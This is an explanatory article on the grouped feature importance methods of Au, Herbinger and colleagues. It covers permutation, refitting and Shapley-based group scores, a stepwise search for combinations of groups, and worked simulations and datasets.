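# Grouped feature importance and the combined features effect plot (Au, Herbinger, Stachl, Bischl and Casalicchio)

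## Why explain groups of features instead of single ones?

Grouped feature importance is a way of explaining a prediction model through sets of input variables instead of one variable at a time. A prediction model takes the values of its features (the input variables, such as a mother's weight and smoking status) and returns an estimate of a target, such as her child's birth weight. A learner is an algorithm that produces models from data. Some learners produce models that a person can read, such as a short decision tree. Others, such as neural networks and random forests (averages over many decision trees), often predict better but produce functions too complicated for anyone to follow. The field of interpretable machine learning develops tools for understanding such functions, and most of these tools examine one feature at a time.

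*Grouped feature importance and combined features effect plot* (Au, Herbinger and colleagues, 2022) extends these tools to groups of features, each treated as one unit. It defines five scores for the importance of a group, a stepwise search for good combinations of groups, and a plot of a whole group's effect on the prediction. Quay Au, Julia Herbinger, Bernd Bischl and Giuseppe Casalicchio worked in the statistics department of LMU Munich, and Clemens Stachl worked at a behavioural science institute in St. Gallen.

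Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021) posted a preprint under the same title on 23 April 2021. The journal *Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery* accepted a revised version on 18 April 2022 and published it online on 18 June (volume 36, pages 1401 to 1450). The revision added a separate section on how to form groups and three small datasets alongside the original one from psychology.

Au and Herbinger share first authorship and wrote the draft and the software. The author statement lists Bischl under conceptualisation, review and editing, funding and supervision. According to Herbinger's dissertation, *On Grouping and Partitioning Approaches in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2023), Bischl and Au together had the idea for the greedy search that picks out the most important groups.

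Herbinger's dissertation also shows where the paper fits in the Munich group's work. It opens with a review, *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020), and then addresses two weaknesses of methods that describe a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. The first is that their output can be too large for people to take in. Herbinger's solution is to group features, and the paper on groups is the only part of the dissertation that does this. The second is that averages can mislead because individual cases differ, so she splits the data into regions.

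### Four tools for single features

The group methods build on four older tools, all of which work on any model because they need only its inputs and outputs. Three of them measure importance, which Au and colleagues relate to the expected loss, meaning the average prediction error on new data (for example, the mean squared error).

Permutation importance starts from a fitted model and a set of test data. One records the model's loss, shuffles the values in one feature's column so that each row receives a value from some other row, and lets the same model predict again. The score of feature j is the rise in loss:

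PFIⱼ = E(L(f(X with column j shuffled), Y)) − E(L(f(X), Y))

Here f is the fitted model, X the features, Y the target, L the loss for one prediction and E the average over the data. Shuffling a feature's column keeps its distribution but breaks its link to the target. If the model never used the feature, its predictions don't change and the score is zero. In practice, people repeat the shuffle several times and average the scores. Leo Breiman introduced the idea for random forests in 2001, and Fisher and colleagues later generalized it to any model.

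Leave-one-covariate-out importance, or LOCO, removes a feature's column and retrains the learner. The score is the loss of the new model minus the loss of the old one. Because it refits the model, LOCO takes far more computing time than a permutation method, which leaves the model unchanged. Permutation importance measures how much one particular model relies on a feature, whereas LOCO measures how much worse the learner does when trained without it. The two can rank features differently on ordinary data. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, trained a random forest on 731 daily counts of bicycle rentals with 12 features. Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the records were in the top six under both methods, but in different orders.

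The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its players. In a model, the features are the players, and each feature's share is the amount it contributes when added to the features before it, averaged over all possible orders. For example, if feature A alone lowers the loss by 6, feature B alone by 4, and both together by 12, then A contributes 6 when added first and 8 when added second, so its share is 7. B's share is 5, and the shares add up to 12. The extra 2 from combining the features is split evenly between them. SHAP, the best-known application, divides up a single prediction in this way, while Casalicchio and others have used the same rule to divide up a model's performance. The amount of computation is a problem because the number of possible feature combinations doubles with each additional feature.

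Partial dependence is about effect, not importance: it traces how the average prediction moves as one feature changes.

PDⱼ(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(feature j set to x, all other features as in row i)

Herbinger illustrates partial dependence with the passengers of the *Titanic*. A random forest predicted a 96.7% chance of survival for a 19-year-old woman in first class. Varying only her age and computing the prediction at each value gives one curve. The average of these curves over all 891 passengers is the partial dependence of survival on age.

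### Where single-feature results go wrong

Correlated features share information about the target, and a learner may split the weight among them in any proportion. Hooker and Mentch showed in *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019) that a feature's permutation score in a linear model grows with the square of its coefficient. If we add an exact copy of an important feature and the learner gives each copy half the original coefficient, each gets a quarter of the original score, although the data contain the same information. LOCO does worse, scoring both copies zero, because the learner can use one when the other is dropped.

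Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups of Features*, ran this experiment with a model that learns one curve per feature and adds the curves up. Given a feature and its duplicate, the model learned half the signal in each curve, and the pair together scored about twice as much as either alone. (Their score is the average size of a feature's contribution, hence halves and not quarters.)

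Such duplicates are common in practice. *Feature redundancy, redshift, and class-prior effects in SDSS-WISE photometric classification* (Sadeghi and Karami, 2026) classifies 3.65 million astronomical sources as galaxies, quasars or stars. Three of its features are the same measured radius in different forms. A tree-based model can make the same splits with any of the three, so their order in a ranking is arbitrary. In a ranking of 25 features that averaged four methods, they came second, fourth and seventh. Under SHAP, one of the four methods, the rank of the logarithm of the radius also varied with the sample. Across resamples of the data, it averaged 12.2 with a standard deviation of 8.7, while under the other three methods it stayed near 3.

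Correlation can also push scores up. If two features rise and fall together, the data contain no rows that pair a large value of one with a small value of the other. Shuffling one column creates such rows, so the model must extrapolate, or predict where it has seen no data. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy. After pregnancy is shuffled, half the pregnant people in the test data may be men. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) add the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born, and they extend the criticism to SHAP. Hooker and Mentch extend it to partial dependence, which also overwrites one feature while leaving the others unchanged.

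How much this distorts the feature ranking depends on the learner. Hooker and Mentch simulated a target as a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Features 1 to 5 had weight 1, and feature 9 had weight 1.2. When all features were independent, linear models, random forests and neural networks ranked them correctly. When features 1 and 2 had a correlation parameter of 0.9, forests and networks ranked these two above features 3 to 5, and often above feature 9. Linear models kept the right order because a straight line continues in the same direction outside the data.

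In a second simulation, the target depended on the first of two correlated features and not on the second. A random forest's predictions were close to the true values for combinations of the features that were well represented in the training data. For combinations far from any training data, each tree relied on points from one end of the data or the other, so the predictions also changed with the second feature. Shuffling that feature therefore raised the loss.

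Ewald and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example that can be checked by hand. A feature x₁ and the target are independent, each with variance 1. A second feature x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, and the model predicts x₁ − x₂. The prediction is always zero, and the mean squared error is 1. Shuffling x₁ alone raises the error to 3, so x₁ gets a permutation score of 2 even though it carries no information about the target.

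One way to avoid implausible combinations of feature values is to shuffle a feature only in ways that respect its relation to the others. Au and colleagues leave these conditional variants aside because the resulting scores measure what a feature adds once all the others are known, which makes them hard to compare with ordinary scores. Shuffling a whole group as a block keeps each row's values within the group together, which prevents implausible combinations there, but they can still arise between the group and the remaining features. In the 2021 preprint, Au and colleagues argued that groups can be chosen so that the methods' assumption of independence holds. The journal version's introduction omits this argument, which seems sensible because groups chosen by subject often correlate with one another.

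Categories raise a different difficulty. Many learners accept only numbers, so analysts recode a feature with four categories as three yes/no columns, with the fourth category as the reference. After that the original feature has no score of its own. Au and colleagues work through an example with two independent features, X₁ and X₂, each with categories 1 to 4, of which 1 and 2 are four times as common as 3 and 4. The target rises by 5 if X₁ is anything other than 1, and by another 5 if X₂ is anything other than 1, plus random noise with variance 1. The two features thus matter equally. Au and colleagues drew 1,000 samples, recoded only X₂, fitted a linear model and measured permutation importance:

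| Shuffled column or columns | Importance |
|---|---|
| X₁ | 2.63 |
| All three X₂ columns jointly | 2.65 |
| "X₂ is 2" alone | 2.45 |
| "X₂ is 3" alone | 1.00 |
| "X₂ is 4" alone | 1.71 |

Only the joint score shows that X₁ and X₂ are equally important. The single scores add up to 5.16 and average 1.72, and neither number matches the joint score.

These numbers are consistent with root-mean-square error, though the paper does not specify the loss. Category 1 makes up 40% of the data. Shuffling moves a row into or out of category 1 with probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, and each such move changes the prediction by 5. This adds an expected 0.48 × 25 = 12 to a mean squared error of 1, so the root-mean-square error should rise by √13 − 1, or about 2.61.

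For single columns, the same calculation gives an expected score of 2.61 for "X₂ is 2" and about 1.35 for each of the two rare categories, so the gap between the rare categories' scores of 1.00 and 1.71 is probably chance. All three categories raise the target by 5. Their scores differ because some categories are more common than others, which is not what a reader would take "importance" to mean. Shuffling one column at a time also produces rows that belong to two categories at once. The model adds 10 for these rows, although X₂ can contribute at most 5.

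The last difficulty is the number of features. One dataset in the journal version is used to predict the heat value of fossil fuels from 129 samples. It has 134 features from the ultraviolet-visible spectrum, 231 from the near infrared, and humidity. One partial dependence plot per feature would mean 366 plots, most of them for a single wavelength that means little without its neighbours. Nobody can keep that many curves in mind, and plots of one or two features cannot show how larger sets act together. If the features are treated as three groups, only three importance scores are needed.

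### Groups from knowledge and groups from data

Any group method first needs the features sorted into groups. In knowledge-driven grouping, subject experts choose the groups. Au and colleagues cite work on satellite images that groups all features from the same sensor, regardless of how they are statistically related. Their own study of smartphone use groups features by type of behaviour. In data-driven grouping, an algorithm chooses the groups, usually by clustering. One team that Au and colleagues cite, working with gene activity measurements that overlapped heavily between genes, clustered similar genes and then picked informative representatives from each cluster.

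Features can be grouped by clustering or by subject knowledge. Clustering puts correlated features in the same group, where shuffling them jointly helps most, but the clusters may not match any concept that a biologist or psychologist has a name for. Groups based on subject knowledge are easy to discuss, but may overlap heavily in what they measure. Au and colleagues mostly assume that the user supplies the groups, though they allow data-driven groups if each has a meaningful interpretation.

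Au et al. write that group and single-feature scores measure different things and are usually not directly comparable. They do not mean to challenge single-feature methods, which they consider useful in their own right. In the model that predicts x₁ − x₂, for example, each feature alone has a permutation score of 2, because the model responds to each. If the two are shuffled as a block, they still cancel, so the error stays at 1 and the pair scores zero. The single-feature scores would help someone checking the model for faults, and the group score would help someone deciding whether to keep collecting the two measurements.

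## How is the importance of a group measured?

The two ways of removing a single feature's information, shuffling and retraining, also work for groups. With either method, one can remove a group's information from a model that has information from all the features, or add it to a model that has none, which gives four scores. A fifth score, based on the Shapley value, averages over the cases in between. Au and colleagues define all five and compare them on a simulation simple enough to work through by hand.

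The simulation has 1,000 rows and three groups of ten features. The features are built from two independent variables, U and V, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Group 1 consists of copies of U with noise added in a tenth of the rows. Group 2 is an almost exact copy of group 1, and group 3 is made from V in the same way that group 1 is made from U. The target is Y = 2U + V plus a little noise, so a learner can estimate the 2U term from group 1, group 2 or both.

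We can do the calculation by hand if we ignore the noise, treat each group as one feature, and assume that the learner splits the weight evenly between U₁ and U₂, the two copies of U. The model then predicts U₁ + U₂ + V without error. If U′ is the value of U in another random row, the average of (U′ − U)² is 2, because U and U′ each have variance 1. The hand calculations are not from Au and colleagues, who report scores only for a model fitted by computer.

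### Shuffling: GPFI and GOPFI

Grouped permutation feature importance (GPFI) is the rise in loss when one shuffles a group G as a block:

GPFI(G) = E(L(f(X with G shuffled), Y)) − E(L(f(X), Y))

Grouped permutation feature importance (GPFI) measures how much a fitted model relies on a group of features when it also has all the other features. The method applies the same random reordering to every column in the group.

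In the example, shuffling group 1 turns the prediction into U′ + U + V. The error is U′ − U, so the mean squared error rises from 0 to 2, and the group's GPFI is 2. Group 2 has the same GPFI, as does group 3, where the error is V′ − V. The three groups tie even though U has twice V's weight in the target, because groups 1 and 2 each supply half of U's weight. If we shuffle groups 1 and 2 together as one group, the prediction becomes 2U′ + V and the error becomes 2(U′ − U). The merged group's GPFI is 8, while the two separate GPFIs add up to 4.

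The score goes back to Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre's *Grouped variable importance with random forests* (2014). They wanted to predict how far aircraft roll on landing from curves recorded in flight, and because they turned each curve into many coefficients, they needed one score per curve. They also proved that, for squared error, if the true relationship is a function of the group plus a function of the other features, the group's score is twice the variance of the group's function. This gives the same numbers as above: U₁ has variance 1 and scores 2, while U₁ + U₂ has variance 4 and scores 8. Single scores add up to the group score if the features in the group are independent and their effects are additive, but not if the features are correlated.

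Gregorutti's team worked only with random forests. Valentin, Harkotte and Popov (2020), in *Interpreting neural decoding models using grouped model reliance*, applied the idea to any model. They recorded the brain waves of ten people holding one, four or seven digits in memory, and trained models to predict the number of digits from the recordings. They grouped the 4,880 features (122 electrodes times 40 frequencies) into frequency bands and regions of the head. The random forests were right 48.5% of the time, against 33.3% by chance, and relied mostly on the alpha band, from 8 to 12 hertz. Valentin's team measured the proportional rise in error, because accuracy varied from person to person, and divided it by the number of features in the group, whereas Au and colleagues use the plain difference.

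*CT Open* (2026) applies grouped importance to predicting the outcomes of clinical trials. It turns each text field of a trial's description into a long vector of numbers, then shuffles each vector as a whole so that a field's score doesn't depend on the vector's length. Shuffling the text fields, such as the details of the trial's endpoints, reduced performance the most.

Group only permutation feature importance (GOPFI) starts from the other end. One shuffles everything, then measures how much lower the loss is if G stays intact:

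GOPFI(G) = E(L(f(X with everything shuffled), Y)) − E(L(f(X with everything except G shuffled), Y))

When all features are shuffled as a block, the example model predicts 2U′ + V′, and its mean squared error is 8 + 2 = 10. With group 1 intact, it predicts U + U′ + V′ and the error falls to 2 + 2 = 4, so group 1 scores 10 − 4 = 6. Group 2 also scores 6. With group 3 intact, the error is 8, so group 3 scores 2. GOPFI measures how much a group alone reduces the error of a model trained on all groups. Au and colleagues doubt that it is very useful by itself and use it mainly for the Shapley score.

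### Retraining: LOGO and LOGI

Leave-one-group-out importance (LOGO) is the rise in loss when the learner has to do without the group from the start:

LOGO(G) = E(L(f₋G(X without G), Y)) − E(L(f(X), Y))

Here f₋G is the model that the learner fits to the reduced data. This is the score to use for deciding whether a group can be dropped without losing performance. GPFI can't answer that question, even when averaged over many fitted models, because none of those models is retrained to compensate for the permuted group.

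Without group 1, the example learner puts all the weight on group 2, predicts 2U₂ + V and still makes no error. Groups 1 and 2 therefore both have a LOGO of 0. Without group 3, the learner misses V, so group 3 has a LOGO of 1. Groups 1 and 2 have a LOGO of 4 when merged, so one can't drop both even though each has a LOGO of 0 on its own.

Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, had already defined importance as the performance lost by excluding a set of features. Their quantity describes the population and does not depend on any learner. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) restates it as a comparison between the best function in a rich class and the best function that ignores the features in question. The second can never beat the first, so the true value is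 never negative. LOGO makes the comparison for one particular learner, which may well perform better without the group, and then the score is negative. *xplainfi* (2026), a paper on an R package for feature importance, also uses the name LOGO and credits it to Au's team.

Leave-one-group-in importance (LOGI) compares a model trained on the group alone with a null model, which always predicts the mean or the most common class:

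LOGI(G) = E(L(f_null, Y)) − E(L(f_G(G alone), Y))

In the example, the null model predicts 0, and its error is the variance of Y, which is 4 + 1 = 5. A model trained on group 1 alone predicts 2U and has an error of 1, so the group's LOGI is 4. Group 2 also has a LOGI of 4. A model trained on group 3 alone has an error of 4, so that group's LOGI is 1. LOGI is useful when every group costs money, for example when a clinic can afford only one kind of measurement for a diagnosis. It is also useful to researchers who want to know which class of behaviour predicts best by itself.

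LOGI and GOPFI both measure how much a group improves prediction on its own, but they use different baselines. LOGI's baseline is a constant prediction, which has an error of 5 in the example. GOPFI's is the fully shuffled model, which has an error of 10 because its predictions still vary widely but are matched to the wrong rows. Their scores are therefore comparable only in relative terms, for instance after dividing each group's score by that of a reference group.

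### Averaging over combinations: GSI

Grouped Shapley importance (GSI) treats the groups as players and shares out the performance among them. With k groups it is

GSI(G) = Σ over S of [(k − 1 − |S|)! × |S|! / k!] × (v(S ∪ G) − v(S))

S runs through every set of groups other than G, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of groups in it. The value function v measures the performance a set achieves. Au and colleagues allow v to be either the GOPFI or the LOGI of the combined set, but use only the GOPFI in their experiments. The bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the groups in S come before G.

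In the example, v is 6, 6 and 2 for the single groups, 8 for any pair and 10 for all three. Group 1 adds 6 if it comes first, 2 if it comes second after group 2, 6 if it comes second after group 3, and 2 if it comes last. With three groups, the weights for these four cases are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so group 1's GSI is 2 + 1/3 + 1 + 2/3 = 4. Group 2 also scores 4, and group 3 scores 2 because it adds 2 in every position. The scores sum to 10, the difference between shuffling everything and shuffling nothing.

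A group contributes its GOPFI when it comes first and its GPFI when it comes last. If v is LOGI instead, the first contribution is LOGI and the last is LOGO. The three groups would then have GSI scores of 2, 2 and 1, which split the credit for U between the two groups that contain it.

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation, so Au and colleagues also give a formula for estimating GSI from M randomly drawn sets. It multiplies each contribution by (k − 1 − |S|)! × |S|! and divides the total by M. These weights are wrong. With three groups and all four possible sets drawn, they are 2/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 2/4, which sum to 1.5 instead of 1, so group 1 in the example would score 6 instead of 4. With five groups they would sum to 7.5. The standard estimator draws random orders of the groups and averages what G adds to the groups before it in each order. Au's team may have intended this, since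 they cap M at k!, the number of orders. The error does not affect their simulation, for which they computed GSI exactly.

### The simulation by hand and by computer

Au and colleagues fitted a support vector machine, which here predicts from a row's similarity to the training rows. They averaged the scores over ten-fold cross-validation, which trains on nine tenths of the data and tests on the remaining tenth, using a different tenth each time.

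| Score | Groups 1, 2, 3 by hand | Groups 1, 2, 3 as published |
|---|---|---|
| GPFI | 2, 2, 2 | 2.64, 2.57, 1.75 |
| GOPFI | 6, 6, 2 | 6.04, 5.90, 1.76 |
| GSI | 4, 4, 2 | 4.12, 4.01, 1.54 |
| LOGI | 4, 4, 1 | 3.93, 3.93, 0.58 |
| LOGO | 0, 0, 1 | −0.01, 0.00, 1.01 |

The simplified model reproduces most of the published scores. The LOGI of 0.58 for group 3 is low, but its standard deviation across the ten folds is 1.01, so the difference could be due to chance.

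The GPFI standard deviations, however, are below 0.1, and groups 1 and 2 clearly score above 2 and above group 3. An uneven split of the weight between the two copies of U would not explain this, because a linear model with weights a and 2 − a on them would give scores of 2a² and 2(2 − a)², which cannot both be above 2. More likely, the support vector machine did not learn a straight line everywhere. Shuffling group 1 creates rows in which the two copies of U differ, so the model must extrapolate.

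The GSI scores support the same conclusion. If a model simply adds up contributions from the groups and the loss is squared error, GSI lies exactly halfway between GPFI and GOPFI. The published GSI scores are about 0.22 below the halfway point for all three groups. A joint effect of all three groups on the loss would put each score below halfway by the same amount, and an additive model has no such effect.

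Au and colleagues conclude from the LOGI and LOGO scores that groups 1 and 2 are interchangeable for prediction. Both scores are needed to show this, because the groups' high LOGI scores don't indicate that they overlap, and two groups of pure noise would also have LOGO scores of 0.

### The fuel data

The same pattern appears in real measurements. Au and colleagues fitted random forests to the 129 fuel samples and scored the near-infrared spectrum (NIR), the ultraviolet-visible spectrum (UVVIS) and humidity as three groups. The scores are differences in mean squared error.

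| Group | GPFI | GOPFI | GSI | LOGI | LOGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIR | 30.51 | 42.20 | 36.21 | 27.35 | 8.34 |
| UVVIS | 2.85 | 14.38 | 7.99 | 15.74 | −2.14 |
| Humidity | 0.01 | 1.26 | 0.24 | −12.17 | 0.14 |

The UVVIS spectrum predicts the heat value fairly well by itself, with a LOGI of 15.74. A forest that has the other two groups does slightly better without it, so its LOGO is −2.14. Its GPFI is still positive because the forest trained on all the groups uses the UVVIS features, and permuting them increases its error. Someone deciding which spectrometer to buy could probably do without UVVIS, although the sample is small and the published table gives no spread for a difference of about 2.

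Humidity has a LOGI of −12.17, which means that a forest trained on humidity alone predicts less accurately than the mean does. This is probably because a forest with a single weak feature fits the noise in its training data.

The birth weight example is the reverse of the UVVIS case. In data on 189 births, the mother's weight ranked first among eight groups under GPFI, GOPFI, GSI and LOGO, but was not in the top three under LOGI. It seems to help only when combined with other information, although the scores are so small that chance may have played a part.

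### When do the features' scores add up to the group's score?

One can also compute Shapley importance for each feature. Au and colleagues examine the difference between a group's GSI and the sum of its features' scores. They break the value function down into a term for each feature, each pair, each triple and so on. The term for a pair is the pair's value minus the terms for its two features, and the terms for larger sets are defined in the same way.

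The Shapley value divides every term equally among the features involved, a known result that Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, also use. GSI divides it equally among the groups involved. The remainder for G follows by subtraction. Au's team give the general argument, and these are the fractions it implies:

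| Features in the term | G's share in GSI | Its features' shares | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inside G | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One inside G, one outside | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Two inside G, one outside | 1/2 | 2/3 | −1/6 |
| One inside G, two in one other group | 1/2 | 1/3 | +1/6 |
| One inside G, two in two other groups | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Two inside G, two in one other group | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Terms for single features and pairs therefore never cause a mismatch. Au and colleagues propose the remainder as a measure of the higher-order interactions that a model has learned between groups, but a larger remainder does not always mean a larger interaction. Some terms that cross groups leave no remainder, and others can cancel each other. For example, if G takes part in two triples of equal size, one with two features inside G and the other with two features in one other group, the −1/6 and the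 +1/6 cancel.

The remainder can also be nonzero when there is no interaction. With three exact copies of U, a target of 2U, and LOGI as the value function, any one copy is enough for a perfect prediction, so every non-empty set has the value 4. If copies 1 and 2 form one group and copy 3 forms another, each group has a GSI of 2 and each copy has a Shapley importance of 4/3. The remainder for the first group is then 2 − 8/3 = −2/3. Since the target is a linear function of U, the triple term comes entirely from redundancy between the copies.

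The GOPFI version of the remainder is a safer sign of interactions. With squared error and a model that only adds up effects of single features, the loss after shuffling contains no terms for sets of three or more features, however strongly the features correlate, so the remainder is zero. Under squared error, a remainder clearly different from zero therefore indicates an interaction in the model, although a zero remainder does not rule one out.

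### Single predictions and a common framework

Two months before the first version of Au's paper, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, applied the Shapley formula to groups to explain individual predictions. Their value function is the expected prediction for one case, given that case's values for the features in S. The group scores can be positive or negative, and they add up to the difference between the case's prediction and the average prediction. GSI describes performance over a whole dataset, so it cannot explain why one person received a high or low prediction.

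In the paper's example, a random forest predicts insurance claims for 10,302 car owners from 23 features, which are divided into three groups. The average predicted probability of a claim was 27.3%. Personal information raised the prediction most for a single mother of four with two children who drive and a 27-mile commute. The track record raised it most for a father of two with a revoked licence and ten points on his record. Grouping also makes the calculation feasible, because going from 50 features to five groups cuts the number of terms by a factor of more than 10¹³.

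Jullum and colleagues proved that their group scores equal the sums of the feature scores if the groups are independent and the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group. In their simulations with a linear model, products of two features from different groups did not make the group scores differ from the sums, but correlation did. The result for products fits the fractions above, which give no difference for pairs of features. In a second model with curved effects, they found a large difference even when the features were independent. But that model, as printed, also contains only single-feature and two-feature terms, so the exact group scores must equal the sums. The difference probably came from approximating each expectation with 1,000 random draws.

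Fumagalli and colleagues, including Herbinger, sort many such methods into one scheme according to what they explain (a single prediction, the variance of the predictions, or performance), how they fill in missing features, and how far they count interactions with other features. A group's "pure" effect is what it adds when no other features are present, its "full" effect is what it adds to all the other features, and its "partial" effect is a weighted average of what it adds to different sets of them. GPFI is a full effect on performance, and GOPFI would be the pure one. GSI has no exact counterpart among the partial effects for groups, because these treat the remaining features individually rather than as groups.

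Fumagalli and colleagues average the model's predictions over all replacement values and then compute the loss, whereas Au's team compute the loss for each shuffled row and then average the losses. In the three-group example, averaging the predictions first turns the prediction without group 1 into U + V, and the group scores 1 instead of 2. The other GPFI and GOPFI scores in the example also halve, so the ranking stays the same, but scores from software using different formulas are not comparable. The scheme does not yet cover LOGO and LOGI, which require retraining, though Fumagalli's team mention retraining as a possible extension.

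## How are groups chosen, and when do the scores mislead?

Picking the groups with the highest scores can give a poor combination. In the simulation with U and V, groups 1 and 2 have the highest LOGI, but both are copies of U. A user who picked these two would get the same information twice and nothing about V. Au and colleagues therefore propose a search that adds one group at a time. They designed it for settings where each additional data source costs money, and for users who want to see how groups work together.

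### Adding one group at a time

The user supplies the groups and a threshold, which is the smallest improvement worth having. The search then runs as follows:

1. Split the data at random into a training set and a test set, and start with no groups.
2. Compute the LOGI of each group on the training set. Keep the best group if its LOGI exceeds the threshold, and otherwise stop.
3. Combine the groups kept so far with each remaining group in turn, and compute the LOGI of each combination. Keep the best combination if it beats the previous LOGI by more than the threshold, and otherwise stop.
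4. Repeat step 3 until the search stops or no groups remain.
5. Start again with a new random split, about 100 times in all, and count how often each combination comes up.

The counts show whether a combination is chosen consistently across splits or only by chance in one. With five groups, the search examines at most 15 of the 31 possible combinations in each split.

This shortcut can make the search miss groups that are useful only together. Ewald and colleagues give an example with two fair coin flips and a target that is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. Neither coin predicts the target by itself, so each has a LOGI of zero and the search stops with no groups, although the two coins together predict the target perfectly. Gregorutti's team had earlier worked in the opposite direction, starting with all groups and removing the least important by permutation score, which would keep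 both coins.

On the three-group simulation, Au's team ran the search on 100 splits with a threshold of 0.001. The search chose group 1 first in 46 splits and group 2 first in 54, and then added group 3 every time. The mean squared error on the test data fell from about 1.2 to 0.2, which matches the drop of 1 in the hand calculation. Even with the low threshold, the search added the second copy of U in only 15 splits. The two copies came first about equally often, but a single run would have made one look better than the other.

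### The smartphone data

Au and colleagues also ran the search on PhoneStudy, a dataset of smartphone logs and personality questionnaires with 624 participants and 1,821 features. Psychologists had sorted the features into five groups by type of behaviour. The target was conscientiousness, a personality trait that covers being reliable, orderly and cautious, and the learner was a random forest. These are the scores, as differences in mean squared error with their standard deviations in cross-validation:

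| Group | GPFI | GOPFI | GSI | LOGI | LOGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App usage | 0.028 ± 0.005 | 0.032 ± 0.009 | 0.031 ± 0.012 | 0.041 ± 0.069 | 0.011 ± 0.019 |
| Overall phone usage | 0.009 ± 0.003 | 0.007 ± 0.011 | 0.012 ± 0.008 | 0.032 ± 0.080 | 0.009 ± 0.014 |
| Communication and social | 0.001 ± 0.003 | 0.000 ± 0.008 | 0.004 ± 0.006 | 0.008 ± 0.070 | 0.001 ± 0.010 |
| Music | 0.002 ± 0.002 | −0.001 ± 0.011 | 0.001 ± 0.006 | −0.019 ± 0.074 | 0.001 ± 0.012 |
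| Mobility | −0.002 ± 0.001 | −0.002 ± 0.011 | 0.000 ± 0.003 | −0.011 ± 0.075 | 0.000 ± 0.006 |

App usage ranks first on all five scores, but the effects are very small. A forest trained on app usage alone had an error of about 0.519 in the search. Adding its LOGI of 0.041 gives an error of roughly 0.56 for the null model, so app usage alone reduces the error by about 7%.

With a threshold of 0.01, the search chose app usage first in 82 of 100 splits and overall phone usage in the other 18, where the average error was 0.526. It combined the two in 73 splits, with an average error of 0.513, and then added music in 9, with an average error of 0.508. Au's team conclude that a researcher who can collect only one kind of data should collect app usage, and that overall phone usage should come second.

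The first recommendation is reasonable, but the second has weak support. The search adds a group only if the error on the training data falls by more than 0.01, yet the average test error fell by 0.006, from 0.519 to 0.513. One likely reason is that the search picks the best of four noisy estimates, which tends to be too optimistic. The averages also cover different sets of splits, so 0.006 is only a rough measure of the gain.

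The evidence on music is weaker still. Au's team suggest that music features may be predictive only alongside other features, because the search sometimes added music even though its LOGI is negative. But nine additions in 100 overlapping splits could easily be chance, and music adds almost nothing to the other four groups, with a LOGO of 0.001 ± 0.012.

### Unequal correlation within groups

The scores can also be misleading about groups when the data are plentiful and the signal is strong. Au and colleagues simulated 1,000 rows with four groups of ten features. Groups 1 to 3 each contributed to the target through the same formula, which used five of the group's ten features, and group 4 contributed nothing. When the features in every group had correlations of about 0.9, all the methods rated groups 1 to 3 as equally important and group 4 as unimportant.

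The team then weakened the correlation to a medium level in group 2 and a low level in group 3, and repeated the simulation 500 times. The scores fell along with the correlation. In a random forest, group 3's permutation scores were on average less than half of group 1's. The drop was smaller for a support vector machine, and refitting scores fell less than permutation scores.

To find out why, the team counted how often the trees in the forest used each feature for their first split, which has the most influence on a tree's predictions. Every feature in group 1, even those with no effect on the target, was used first more often on average than any feature in the other groups. This makes sense because the features in group 1 are nearly copies of one another, so a split on any of them captures much of the group's effect, whereas a split on a feature in group 3 captures mostly that feature's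 own effect.

The three groups are not quite equally important in truth, though Au's team treat them as if they were. Gregorutti's team showed that a perfect model would give each group a GPFI of twice the variance of its contribution. The simulation weakens the correlation by replacing some values with a weighted average of the shared variable and noise, and these averages vary less than the values they replace. The variance of group 3's contribution is about 78% of group 1's, calculated by hand from the published formula. Even a perfect model would therefore score group 3 somewhat lower, so only the rest of the drop is due to the forest.

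All five scores describe what a model or learner has picked up, which can differ from the process that generated the data. Au's team advise caution when the strength of correlation differs a lot between groups, especially with random forests. The support vector machine was less affected, so comparing the scores from two different learners is an easy check.

### Groups of different sizes

Large groups often score higher simply because they contain more features. Gregorutti's team therefore divided each group's score by its number of features, reasoning that the smaller of two equally important groups is preferable. Luo, Li and Cao (2026) similarly average the Shapley scores of a group's members in *GRASP*, a method for selecting features from medical data.

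Au and colleagues show that dividing a group's score by its size can reverse a ranking. In their simulation, group 1 has six features and group 2 has two, all independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The target is the sum of two features from group 1 and one from group 2, each multiplied by 2, plus noise. Over 500 repetitions with a random forest, the average GSI was about 1.1 for group 1 and 0.55 for group 2, which is the correct ratio. Dividing by group size gives 0.18 and 0.27, so group 2 ranks first although it contains half as much information.

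The divided score also depends on how many useless features a group includes. Removing the four useless features from group 1 would raise its divided score from 0.18 to 0.55 without changing what the group can predict. Dividing makes sense if each feature costs money to collect, but not if the question is which group predicts best. Au's team recommend computing the Shapley importance of the individual features as well. In this simulation, the individual scores add up to the group score and show which features a user could drop.

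### Correlation between groups

Au and colleagues recommend refitting scores when groups correlate with one another. These scores are practical to compute as long as there are few groups. They prefer permutation scores for nearly uncorrelated groups because permutation takes less time to compute.

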